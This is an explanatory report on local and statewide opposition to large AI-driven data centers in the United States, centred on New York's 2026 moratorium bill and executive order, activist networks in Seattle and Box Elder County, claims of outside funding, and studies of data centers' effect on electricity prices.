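# Grassroots Opposition to Data Centers and New York's 2026 Moratorium Vote

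## What is being fought over, and who decides?

A data center is one or more buildings that house computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. In 2025 and 2026, residents of many American towns and counties tried to keep large new data centers out, or at least to delay them until rules were in place. In New York, both houses of the Legislature voted on June 4, 2026 for a bill called the Responsible Data Center Development Act (the Act), which would stop state environmental permits for large data centers for a year. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it that summer, but on July 14 she issued a narrower pause, Executive Order No. 62.

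Companies have run data centers for decades to store records and serve web pages, but artificial intelligence has made them larger. Training a large AI model takes thousands of processors working on one calculation and constantly exchanging results, which is a good reason to put them in one place. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), describes the "hyperscale" data centers built to meet this demand. They have at least 5,000 servers and at least 10,000 square feet, and some cover a million square feet or more. Roughly half of a data center's electricity powers the computing equipment, and about 40 percent goes to cooling it.

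Power is the better measure of size, and the one that lawmakers use. A traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), and a hyperscale AI center can draw more than 100 MW, according to the International Energy Agency's overview *Artificial intelligence*. U.S. data centers used about 4.7 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, according to the federal estimate that Lawson and colleagues cite. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that this share will reach 11.8 percent by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

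Data centers are also spreading to new places. Fifteen states accounted for 80 percent of data center electricity use in 2024, but Lawson and colleagues report that developers now expect to build more in other regions, some of them rural, because the established markets cannot supply power soon enough. Most of the biggest projects are still fairly close to a city. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) finds that 19 of 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers (40 miles) of a city of at least 100,000 people. Land 40 miles from a city is often farmland or a small town, with a part-time board that has never handled such an application.

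### What a megawatt means in households

Megawatts measure how fast a site uses electricity, while household bills count kilowatt-hours, the amount used over time. A 1,000-watt heater uses one kilowatt-hour in an hour. The average American home used 863 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, according to *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, a table from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). That is 10,356 kilowatt-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year, or 1.18 kilowatts on average, so one megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) matches the average use of about 846 homes. New York homes use less, 571 kilowatt-hours a month, so one megawatt there matches about 1,280 homes.

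| Constant demand | Average U.S. homes | Average New York homes | Where the figure comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 17,000 | 26,000 | Size at which the Act applies |
| 50 MW | 42,000 | 64,000 | Size at which the executive order applies |
| 300 MW | 254,000 | 384,000 | Projects in Tonawanda and Lysander, New York |
| 1,000 MW (1 gigawatt) | 846,000 | 1.3 million | About a twelfth of the data center requests in New York's grid queue |

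These are upper estimates because they assume a data center runs at its full rating every hour of the year, whereas the Act counts peak demand, the most a site draws at any one time. They also compare energy use over a year, but utilities build for the few hours of highest demand. Homes draw well above their average on a hot afternoon, so the same megawatts match fewer homes then. The IEA uses a rounder conversion, 100,000 households for 100 MW, and says the largest data center now under construction would use as much electricity as 2 million households, which by that ratio is about 2,000 MW.

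New York officials took notice because data centers were requesting so much power. Hochul's order cites nearly 12 gigawatts (GW) of data center requests in the state's interconnection queue in May 2026, including more than 8 GW that arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Running constantly, 12 GW would match the electricity use of about 15 million New York homes, about twice the state's 7.4 million residential customers.

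Some of this demand will probably never appear, because an interconnection queue is a list of requests and developers abandon many of them. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis in which Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60 percent of the national capacity scheduled for the next year or two to come online on time. They also cite a study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, which found that the demand forecasts tend to be too high. Grid operators in many parts of the country lowered their own forecasts for the summer of 2026 because large customers were connecting more slowly than planned. Peak demand was still expected to rise by 11 GW from the year before, mostly because of data centers.

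### The approvals a project needs

A developer first needs a site whose zoning allows a data center, or a zoning change, and usually a local body's approval of the site plan. A town board, planning board or county commission makes these decisions, mostly in public meetings, and this is where residents have their most direct say. In May 2026, more than 350 people came to a town board meeting in Lysander, near Syracuse, to oppose a 300 MW data center on a 120-acre campus. The board voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy research institute in Albany. But in Box Elder County, Utah, commissioners approved a huge data center called the Stratos Project in front of about 1,100 people, and some commissioners said the law left them little choice.

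Environmental permits come next, mostly from the state. In New York, the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) issues them, and a large data center may need approvals for wetlands, air emissions, water and stormwater. Some of these requirements come from federal statutes such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, which state agencies largely administer. Data centers can need air permits partly because of their backup generators. The 635 MW project near Massena, on New York's northern border, would have 316 diesel generators. Residents can file comments, speak at a hearing if the agency holds one, and sue over a faulty review. Agency staff make the decision by applying legal standards, so a well-documented objection to the stormwater plan will probably influence them more than a large turnout.

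Then the project needs electricity. Most developers prefer to buy it from the local utility, which studies whether the new load would threaten reliability in the hours of highest demand. If it would, the customer must wait for the utility or others to build new lines or power plants, which typically takes several years longer than building the data center. In New York, the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the grid, manages the queue. Residents have little part in this engineering study.

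A developer can avoid some of this by building a power plant on the site. About a quarter of planned data center capacity was to use on-site power, according to a private database that Lawson and colleagues cite, but only 2.2 percent of the announced on-site power was running by mid-2026. Most of the proposed on-site plants would burn natural gas, so their developers would still need air permits from the state.

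The last issue is what customers pay for electricity. A state commission, which in New York is the Public Service Commission (PSC), approves what a utility may collect from its customers. It can also put very large users on a large-load tariff, a separate set of prices and contract terms. The commission controls only part of the final bill, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sets the rates for long-distance transmission, and in regions with competitive power markets, including New York, auctions between power plants largely set the price of the electricity itself. Ratepayers can comment when a utility asks for new rates, and they have a stake even if they live hundreds of miles from the nearest data center. At this stage they can influence who pays for the wires and power plants, but other authorities mostly decide whether the data center is built.

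Developers pursue several of these approvals at once, and a project can stall at any of them. In early June 2026, the Massena project was before the town's planning board. The developer of a 200 MW center in Ilion had applied to a DEC program for cleaning up contaminated land. A 300 MW project on a former coke plant site in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was on hold because of a backlog at the grid operator. The developer of a 180 MW center in Albany had not yet filed anything with the city. The Rockefeller Institute of Government describes public opposition to all four projects.

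### What a moratorium stops

A moratorium is a temporary halt on issuing permits or accepting applications, usually while officials write rules. It normally applies to one approval. Lysander's moratorium halts the town's approval, while the Act and the executive order both concern state environmental permits. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott targeted the grid connection. Because a project needs every approval on the list, withholding one can be enough to delay it, unless the project already has that approval.

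A moratorium can come too late to stop a project. Box Elder County passed a six-month moratorium on June 10, too late to affect Stratos. *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that New York's executive order covers only projects whose state approvals were still pending or incomplete on July 14, and only discretionary approvals, which call for an agency's judgment. A developer who already held the necessary permits could go on building, so the opening line of the Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), that no large data centers can be built in the state for up to a year, is too strong.

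Whether a moratorium applies also depends on a data center's size. Neither New York measure covers a 15 MW data center, and only the Act covers a 30 MW one. Among the 14 states whose legislatures had considered a moratorium by June 2026, the Rockefeller Institute of Government found thresholds ranging from 1 MW in Virginia's bill to 100 MW in Oklahoma's, while several bills set no threshold. Existing data centers can normally keep operating. The exception among these states was a Wisconsin bill that would have barred them from operating until they met certain conditions.

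### From local fights to the governor's desk

Local governments as far apart as Groton, Connecticut, and Peculiar, Missouri, adopted moratoriums or bans before any state did. Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. In May, Hill County, Texas, south of Dallas, approved a one-year pause after hours of hostile testimony (Insurance Journal, *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke*, 2026). New York's two houses passed the Act on June 4, and Hochul signed her executive order on July 14. On August 3, Abbott ordered Texas regulators to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any of those projects could move forward, but the order did not affect data centers already operating (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). New York's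 Act was still unsigned on December 2, when Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reported that it was on its way to Hochul's desk and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it.

"New York's moratorium" can therefore mean either the executive order or the Legislature's bill, and the coverage does not always make clear which. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a law firm's client note from late July, is about the executive order. The Legislature's bill had not become law.

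### The claim that the movement is winning

Between the vote and the order, the journalist Nick Engelfried made the opponents' case for optimism in an article. Waging Nonviolence, which covers protest movements, published it first as *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, and Truthdig then ran it as *The Data Center Backlash Uniting America* (2026). Truthdig's subtitle describes a wave of organized fury that is "growing — and winning — in both blue and red parts of the country", meaning Democratic- and Republican-leaning places. Engelfried writes that to activists fighting data centers around the country, the New York vote "seems like a turning point."

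Growth is the easiest part of this to check, since one can count moratoriums and member groups. "Winning" needs a standard, and the article offers several without choosing between them, including the number of local moratoriums and the dollar value of projects stalled or defeated. According to Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local opposition, opponents stalled or defeated more than $150 billion worth of projects in 2025. That figure combines delayed and defeated projects, and the Tonawanda developer, for one, calls its hold temporary. The plainest statement of victory, "we're winning", comes from Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group that supported the New York bill. Engelfried attributes the claim of a turning point to activists, which is weaker than asserting it himself.

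He does report defeats, including the Maine veto and the approval of Stratos, and he notes that the New York bill still needed Hochul's signature. He finished the article after June 11, since it describes a conference call on that date as a past event, and before the governor acted on July 14. By the beginning of December, the vote he started from had still not stopped any permits. The state permits on hold in New York since July are on hold because of the executive order, which was issued after he wrote.

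## Who are the activists, and how do they organize?

The opposition groups are only loosely connected, although the activists Engelfried quoted speak of one movement. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) reports more than 800 opposition groups in 49 states and describes "a series of distinct fights unfolding simultaneously." No one appears to have surveyed the people in these groups, so the evidence about their backgrounds is mostly journalism and the groups' own accounts.

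### Who takes part

*Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) is the closest thing to a systematic study of who the activists are. It draws on nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states, 1,707 of which discussed data centers. A language model labeled about 10,000 passages by speaker and tone. Negative comments outweighed positive ones by about 60 percentage points in meetings where members of the public did most of the talking, while positive comments led by nearly 25 points where only officials spoke. The transcripts don't record speakers' incomes, jobs or politics, and people who are content with a project have less reason to attend a hearing.

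Writers on the left disagree about whether the opponents are mostly well-off. In the socialist magazine Jacobin, the sociologist Holly Buck attributed the resistance to educated middle-class people protecting their own neighborhoods. A director at the advocacy group Public Citizen replied that it comes mainly from working-class communities. A data scientist then matched 1,479 operating, proposed and cancelled data centers with census data in *Data Center Blocking Ain't Class Warfare*, a blog post he called non-rigorous. He found that almost one in five data centers met resistance in neighborhoods with below-median wealth, compared with fewer than one in 25 in the richest quarter.

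That is weak evidence for the working-class view because it describes neighborhoods, and the people who organize in a poor neighborhood may not be poor. Operating data centers also tend to be in richer areas, and many probably opened before opposition was common. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) cites contrary research on housing disputes, which found that homeowners with time to attend hearings have an outsized influence on land-use decisions.

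Many of the people in the news coverage are new to activism. Jackie McGuire, who works in AI and cybersecurity, at first offered to help the town council in Marana, Arizona, assess a proposed data center. When she heard nothing back, she looked into the developer and began to worry about power, water and what would happen if the AI boom ended. In December 2025 she spoke at a planning meeting, and her remarks went viral. In The 19th's *Meet the women leading the people-powered push against data centers* (2026), McGuire says she doesn't oppose AI or data centers but wants towns to have impartial advice before they decide.

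Other opponents are defending their own land. Elena Schlossberg got involved a decade ago when she tried to stop a data center next to her property in Virginia, and she now leads the nonprofit Save Prince William County, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune (2026) described crowds of angry residents at once-quiet board meetings in farming towns and suburbs, including a Pennsylvania man who told township supervisors that the site was literally in his backyard. But only 8 percent of American opponents in one survey live near a data center, according to Bove (2026).

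Established organizations often got involved later than local residents. Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, which works to protect Southern forests, told Truthdig that the size and speed of the proposals caught many organizations "kind of flat-footed," so communities had to do the first organizing themselves. The NAACP, a civil-rights organization, got involved relatively early. In June 2025 it announced that it would sue Elon Musk's company xAI over gas turbines powering a data center near Memphis, and it filed the suit in April 2026. Abre' Conner, who directs the NAACP's environmental justice work, told The 19th that people around the country then emailed her every day asking what to do about a data center in their community. The organization wrote them a guide called the Frontline Framework. Conner argues that developers are choosing places that already have heavy industry, a history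 of disinvestment and a large Black population.

The activists' politics vary widely. Democratic socialists have organized in Seattle and New York, while in Utah environmentalists have worked alongside Mormon Women for Ethical Government. Labor is divided because data centers provide well-paid construction work. In Lowell, Massachusetts, the business manager of Local 103, a building-trades union, called the data center company Markley "a great partner of ours" in an email to Working Mass, a Boston democratic socialist publication that sides with the residents (*The Dungeon Over Lowell*).

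### Seattle

In the fall of 2025, the climate group 350 Seattle, a group called Seattle Troublemakers and the local Democratic Socialists of America held panel discussions about data centers and the AI industry. No company had publicly announced a large data center in the city, and the organizers mainly expected to help towns in central Washington that already faced proposals.

In April 2026, news broke that four companies were seeking permits for at least five large data centers in Seattle. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle told Truthdig that these would use about a third as much energy as the whole city. The groups already had a list of interested people from the panels, and supporters sent the City Council more than 96,000 emails. If each supporter emailed all nine council members, fewer than 11,000 people took part. The emails still persuaded the council to act. Within weeks, officials were drafting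 a moratorium and, according to Jones, competing for the credit. The council unanimously passed a one-year moratorium on June 9.

Two of the projects escaped the moratorium because they had entered the permit process before it took effect, Krieg (2026) reported on October 20 in *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center*. The two, Digital Realty's six-story building downtown and a nine-story data center in the SODO district, would together add nearly 100 MW at peak, about 5 percent of the city's highest demand. If Jones was right, the original five projects would have used about 370 MW, so the moratorium seems to have held back most of the proposed capacity. 350 Seattle has since turned to the permit process and is asking supporters to testify for a longer environmental review of the downtown building.

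The campaign also influenced nearby cities. Federal Way, south of Seattle, adopted a one-year moratorium in July, after Seattle, Burien and other Washington cities had adopted theirs, according to *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers* (Josie, 2026). On the day of the Seattle vote, activists announced a statewide coalition to push for data center bills in the next legislative session.

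### Box Elder County, Utah

On a Saturday in late April 2026, Deeda Seed, a Salt Lake City campaigner for the Center for Biological Diversity, learned that the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary wanted to build a data center complex, the Stratos Project, near the Great Salt Lake. The county commissioners were due to vote on Monday. Seed and other activists called everyone they could, and about 180 people came to protest. The commissioners postponed the vote for a week. Opponents used the time to gather a larger crowd, and about 1,100 people were there when the commissioners approved the project.

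The opponents kept organizing, and by mid-July a group called Grow the Flow had held four public forums. At the fourth, a board member of the Utah Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), the state body that backs Stratos, took questions from the public (McKane, 2026, *MIDA Board member faces questions at Box Elder data center forum*). Another group, Box Elder Accountability Referendum, petitioned to put the county's approval to a popular vote and went to court after the county rejected its petition. In August, the county and O'Leary asked the judge to dismiss the case (Winslow, 2026, *O'Leary, Box Elder County ask for dismissal of lawsuit over citizen referendum*). The case was still pending in mid-September, and it depends partly on whether the approval was an administrative decision, which voters generally cannot overturn (Banta, 2026, *A fight over one word could help decide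 whether Box Elder voters*).

The nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents filed a separate suit in June, accusing the county and MIDA of violating residents' rights (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights*). By the time KSL published *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*, there were three lawsuits, but the public debate had died down.

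On December 2, the commissioners replaced their expiring six-month moratorium on later projects with a permanent ban on large data centers in the unincorporated parts of the county. The rule allows only data centers that need less than 10 MW of power and less than 10 acre-feet of water a year. The commissioners also zoned the land that had no zoning when O'Leary's plan arrived. County staff had used suggestions from Stratos opponents, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. Commissioner Lee Perry, who lost his seat in the June Republican primary partly because of Stratos, told KSL that he wished the county had passed such a law years ago.

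Stratos is exempt from the new rule and can still go ahead. KSL gives its planned power supply as 7.5 megawatts, presumably meaning gigawatts, since a 7.5-megawatt data center would be allowed under the rule without an exemption. The final size is uncertain because O'Leary was scaling the project back under public pressure, according to an NBC report cited in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026).

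Timing seems to matter. Seattle's organizers had a head start of several months, while Box Elder's had a weekend. Miklian matched 2,191 data center projects with 603 local restrictions in 445 counties. After a first project became public, 33 counties adopted their first restriction within six months, and only nine did so in the next six.

### New York's network

New York's campaign also grew out of fights over single sites. In western New York, the Tonawanda Seneca Nation led the opposition to a 500 MW data center on the border of its reservation, at the STAMP industrial site in Genesee County. PUSH Buffalo and the Clean Air Coalition of Western New York organized in and around Buffalo. Seneca Lake Guardian and No Data Center FLX were active in the Finger Lakes. In the Hudson Valley, residents fought proposals in Orangeburg and East Fishkill, and East Fishkill adopted a three-year moratorium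 in June 2026. Mohawks United in Safety and Health formed more recently to oppose data centers near the Canadian border.

These groups had statewide allies. MediaJustice, a national group that campaigns on technology and race, credits an alliance called New York State Fights Data Centers with helping to pass the moratorium bill. NY Renews, a coalition of nearly 400 climate, labor, youth and community groups, supported the Tonawanda Seneca and Mohawk campaigns and then the bill.

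Food & Water Watch brought professional lobbying and a single demand, a statewide moratorium. *How We Pressed Pause on Data Centers in New York*, written by its staff, describes the group joining existing fights and uniting them behind that demand. The staff began drafting the bill with State Senator Liz Krueger in December 2025. Volunteers met weekly to prepare for visits to legislators, and they generated more than 12,000 emails and 1,200 phone calls. The group also bused more than 100 people to Albany for a rally and lobbying day. These figures come from the group itself, which has an interest in claiming credit. But its staff also credit local groups with teaching the rest of the movement how to work through town and county procedures, and with supplying many of the speakers at rallies.

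Food & Water Watch (2026) sent Governor Hochul a letter on July 13 that gives some idea of who belongs to this network. About 100 organizations signed it, including lake and watershed associations, several orders of Catholic sisters, the state conference of the NAACP, chapters of the progressive group Indivisible, New York City's Democratic Socialists and Citizens for Lysander. None of the signers has a recognizably conservative name. The organizations that lobby Albany lean left, though Republicans may well come to the hearings.

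The network stayed active after the governor's order. Around the end of August, about 200 people gathered in Lansing, in the Finger Lakes, to ask her to sign the bill as well. The company TeraWulf wants to turn a former power plant there into a 150 MW data center, and it expects that the order won't stop the project, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026).

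### The Stop Data Centers Coalition

The national coalition began on June 11, 2026, a week after the New York vote, with a call that hundreds of activists joined. Eight organizations coordinate it: Food & Water Watch, MediaJustice, GreenLatinos, Our Revolution, Third Act, Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana, the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network and the Pennsylvania chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility. They plan to share information, lend national groups' staff and members to local campaigns, and press Congress for a nationwide halt.

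The coalition's size is unclear. On the call, Emily Wurth of Food & Water Watch said that more than 500 organizations from 47 states had joined. That day's press release, Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), gives the same figures in its headline, but its text counts more than 520 organizations from 48 states as signers of a letter to Congress. A day later, Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) claimed members in every state. The coalition seems to count every signer of the letter as a member, though signing a letter takes much less effort than running a campaign.

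Its tallies of local victories vary too. In the same two days, its members reported 17, 20 and 25 local moratoriums in North Carolina. The highest figure includes tribal governments, which may explain part of the difference.

The coalition's slogan, "No New Data Centers!", goes further than many local activists do. McGuire wants a pause until towns understand the costs and benefits. Raj Mirpuri, a machine learning researcher who organizes with Seattle's Democratic Socialists, wants to use the city's moratorium to write rules on transparency, energy, water and community benefits. All of them can support a moratorium, but they may disagree when one expires and officials propose conditions for building.

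### Tactics, and how they spread

Residents usually start by filling the room at a public meeting, which requires hearing about it in time. In 15 counties, Miklian found local news reports that gave the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting, typically with 12 days' notice. Residents attended or spoke in 11 of those counties. Some developers make this harder by negotiating in private. Before a proposal in Tucson became public, officials had to sign an agreement not to discuss the details with residents. *The Infrastructure Divide*, a 2026 analysis of Reddit posts, found that "community resistance and secrecy" was the second-largest theme among reasons for opposition, with 83 posts, or about a third.

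When a board approves a project anyway, opponents often try to put it to a popular vote. In Marana, McGuire helped collect almost 3,000 signatures for a referendum, but the town rejected the petition on a technicality and she went to court. Box Elder's petitioners met a similar obstacle. A public vote is easier to get when the council sides with residents. In Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, residents attended council meetings for months, and the council then banned data centers and put a further ban on the June ballot, according to Common Dreams. Voters approved the ballot measure.

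Some opponents run for office. McGuire and two other women in Marana did so in 2026, and the progressive Working Families Party has been recruiting local candidates around the country to fight data centers. A spokesperson told The 19th that 40 percent of the applicants were women. Some violence has been connected with the opposition, but the campaigns described here relied on meetings, petitions, lawsuits and elections.

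Campaigns learn these methods from each other. By July 2025, Schlossberg had taken calls from Oregon, Missouri, Indiana, Maryland and Georgia, according to OPB's *Virginia is for … data centers* (2025). Newcomers can also use MediaJustice's toolkit *The People Say No* (2025), which has fact sheets, role-playing exercises and worksheets for researching a project. Mistakes can spread the same way. Adhikari's *Real Fears, Travelling Facts* (2026) analyzed 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centers in local meetings and found that residents in different places cite the same cases but tell different versions of them.

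Miklian tested whether shared organizations help restrictions spread. In the three months after a county adopted its first restriction, other counties with the same opposition group adopted one at a rate of about 7 percent a month, compared with about 0.1 percent for all counties. But the 7 percent figure is based on only 16 cases, and after adjusting for other differences between the counties, Miklian could not rule out that the connection had no effect. Groups may also choose to work in places already receptive to restrictions.

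### Does outside money drive the protests?

Supporters of data centers have argued that the protests are less local than they look. Power the Future, an advocacy group for the energy industry, published a chart that links national organizations and their donors to more than 188 opposition groups and puts the word "local" in quotation marks. The Washington Free Beacon reported in *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* that the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and other foreign donors have given nearly $40 million to organizations that signed a letter calling for a national moratorium.

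National groups do have wealthy donors, some of them foreign. But many of the groups also work on other issues, so the total does not measure how much went to fighting data centers. A spokeswoman for Wyss's foundation told the Washington Free Beacon that it was not involved in the letter and that its grants were "unrelated." None of this is evidence that donors paid for the crowds in Box Elder or Lysander.

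Critics also point to coordination. WHMI, a Michigan radio station, carried a story about a report that described it as suspicious that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium only 107 days after the letter. The national groups coordinate openly, and Food & Water Watch takes credit for pushing the two lawmakers to act.

The most serious accusation is that China is behind the protests. O'Leary has accused the Stratos opposition of this, and AI industry groups have accused the movement in general. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said "We haven't found much" when asked about a Chinese effort, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). OpenAI did report a cluster of accounts originating in China that posted messages against data centers. Experts quoted in WIRED's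 *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* thought any such interference was probably adding to existing tensions, and they doubted the claims about funding. Food & Water Watch called the accusation "ludicrous."

The order of events also suggests that most opposition starts locally. In New York, Food & Water Watch joined fights that residents had already started. Of the 430 first restrictions that Miklian examined nationally, only 16 followed a restriction in a county with the same opposition group. His data on groups are poor. In a check of 100 records, the source excerpts fully supported the named group in only seven. He probably missed some connections, but national direction could be the main explanation only if he missed a great many.

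## Do data centers raise other people's electricity bills?

The share of respondents in Heatmap Pro polling who blamed data centers for higher electricity prices rose from 28 percent in the summer of 2025 to 53 percent by early summer 2026. *Rising Electricity Rates*, an issue brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), a think tank, reports these figures and argues that the public is mistaken. The Trump administration and the utility industry also deny that data centers are to blame, according to *What AI data centers do — and don't do — to electricity prices* (Plautz and Marshall 2026). Economists have published estimates in both directions, partly because they measured different prices in different years.

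### How a data center can raise other bills

A large data center usually needs new high-voltage lines and a substation. The utility often pays for them and recovers the money from its customers over several decades. State commissions divide the cost among classes of customers, such as households and factories, using formulas mostly written before single customers used as much electricity as a city. If a data center pays less than the costs it adds, other customers make up the difference. Outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened, because the utility and the data center may have signed a confidential contract. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), a paper from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, warns that such contracts could be passing technology companies' energy costs on to the public. Investor-owned utilities still have a reason to welcome data centers, because they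 earn a regulated profit on what they build.

A data center can also raise the price of the electricity itself. In a competitive market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs in a given hour sets the price for all of them. *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), calculates that producing a megawatt-hour (MWh, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours) in 2025 cost an average of $31 at a coal unit, $47 at a gas unit and $356 at an oil unit. When plenty of gas plants are idle, a new data center barely changes the price. When nearly all of them are running, the same data center can force the operator to turn to oil, and everyone who buys at the wholesale price then pays more, even if the data center paid for all its own wires.

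Some regions also have a wholesale capacity market, which pays power plant owners to commit to having their plants available in a future year, especially when demand is highest. Owners receive this payment even if their plants seldom run. PJM Interconnection has the largest capacity market in the United States and runs the grid in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. It normally buys capacity three years ahead, in an auction based on its demand forecast. Most of the region usually pays the same price, so a forecast of more data centers in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey.

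Forecasts can be too high, leading utilities and grid operators to build or buy capacity for data centers that never open. If the developer has abandoned the project, the remaining customers may have to pay for the unused substation or power plant. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's advocate for utility customers, objected in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) that the forecasts submitted to PJM totaled 32 GW of new data center demand for 2028. The office estimated that a 1 GW data center costs about $30 billion to build, so developers would have to spend around $960 billion to meet that forecast. It also noted that PJM's expected growth was as large as some estimates for the entire country.

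### How a data center can lower them

Much of an electricity bill covers costs that hardly depend on how much power people use, such as poles, lines and existing power plants. If the grid has room for a new customer who pays a share of these costs, everyone else's share shrinks. Data centers can help reduce other customers' shares because they use power day and night, including hours when much of the grid would otherwise sit idle. *Large Load Economics* (2026), a paper by the consultancy E3, makes this case but adds that the effect depends on grid conditions and on how utilities set their rates.

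Suppose a utility with 500,000 households spends $30 million a year on an upgrade for a data center. If the households pay for all of it, each pays $60 more a year. If the data center pays 80 percent, the households owe the remaining $6 million, or $12 each. If the data center pays for the whole upgrade and contributes another $20 million a year toward costs all customers share, each household saves $40 a year.

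The example leaves out wholesale prices. An increase of half a cent per kilowatt-hour would cost a household with average American use about $52 a year, more than the $40 it had saved.

### What happened to household prices through 2024

The best-known evidence that growth in electricity use can lower prices comes from Ryan Wiser and colleagues (2025) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who compared states between 2019 and 2024. Inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew most and generally rose where it shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. A statistical analysis that accounted for other factors confirmed the pattern. But the study covered growth in all electricity use, of which data centers are only a part, and companies may have chosen to expand where power was cheap. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026)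 mentions an exception to the laboratory's findings in the PJM region, which includes most of Virginia, the state with the most data center capacity.

In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to isolate the effect of data centers on electricity prices. They needed a factor that influences where companies build data centers but is otherwise unrelated to electricity prices, and chose the length of highway that the 1947 interstate plan gave each state. Companies tend to build data centers near fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow the interstates. Using data from 2015 to 2024, they estimated that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.2 percent.

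This method only works if the highway plan has no other effect on electricity prices after adjusting for population and economic output, and no test can fully confirm that. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Watten and colleagues say that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's rates by 6 percent, but that figure applies their estimate for the whole decade. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large and would mean a reduction of less than 3 percent. Two of the three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities.

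Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Who Pays for Growth?*, an MIT working paper revised in October. They linked the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 to the prices and investments of individual utilities. They found that each arrival raised residential rates by 2.1 percent and average rates for all customers by 2.7 percent. The effect was concentrated among investor-owned utilities, whose rates rose by 5.6 percent on average. These utilities invested more after a data center arrived, and regulators let them recover more from customers. Prices rose less where the data center helped the utility use its grid more fully, as the fixed-cost argument predicts.

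A third study, from the University of Southern California (USC), found hardly any effect. When a utility's data center capacity doubled, residential prices were 0.62 percent higher, or less than $1 a month for a typical household, according to NCEA, whose brief shares an author with the study. The increase appeared mainly at electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities, with no significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which contradicts Meeks and colleagues. The results may differ partly because many places in the USC study already had data centers when its data began, so it often measured the effect of adding another one. The study's retail price results are also only associations, so they don't show that data centers caused the increase.

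The MIT paper and the highway study may differ because they compared different things. A utility can raise its rates to pay for a data center's equipment while the statewide average barely moves. Timing may matter too, since Watten and colleagues found no immediate effect on prices and concluded that the savings take time to appear. None of the three studies found that data centers raised or lowered the average household's price by more than about 6 percent. Average U.S. prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, according to a Columbia University literature review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. They rose faster than inflation in 2025, which the review attributes to various regional causes, not growing demand alone.

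### What has happened in PJM since 2025

Most of these data end before the sharpest increase in capacity prices, on June 1, 2025, when PJM's capacity price rose to more than nine times the previous year's. The table combines auction prices from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), costs reported by the trade publication Utility Dive (2025), and demand figures from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for problems.

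| Year of service, from June 1 | Capacity price per MW per day | Total cost | Data center demand in PJM's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7.9 GW |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | about $16.1 billion | 12.0 GW |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17.1 GW |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21.5 GW |

At $325, capacity costs about $119 a year for each kilowatt a household uses at the peak, compared with about $11 at the 2024–25 price. Temporary caps kept prices in the last three auctions from going higher.

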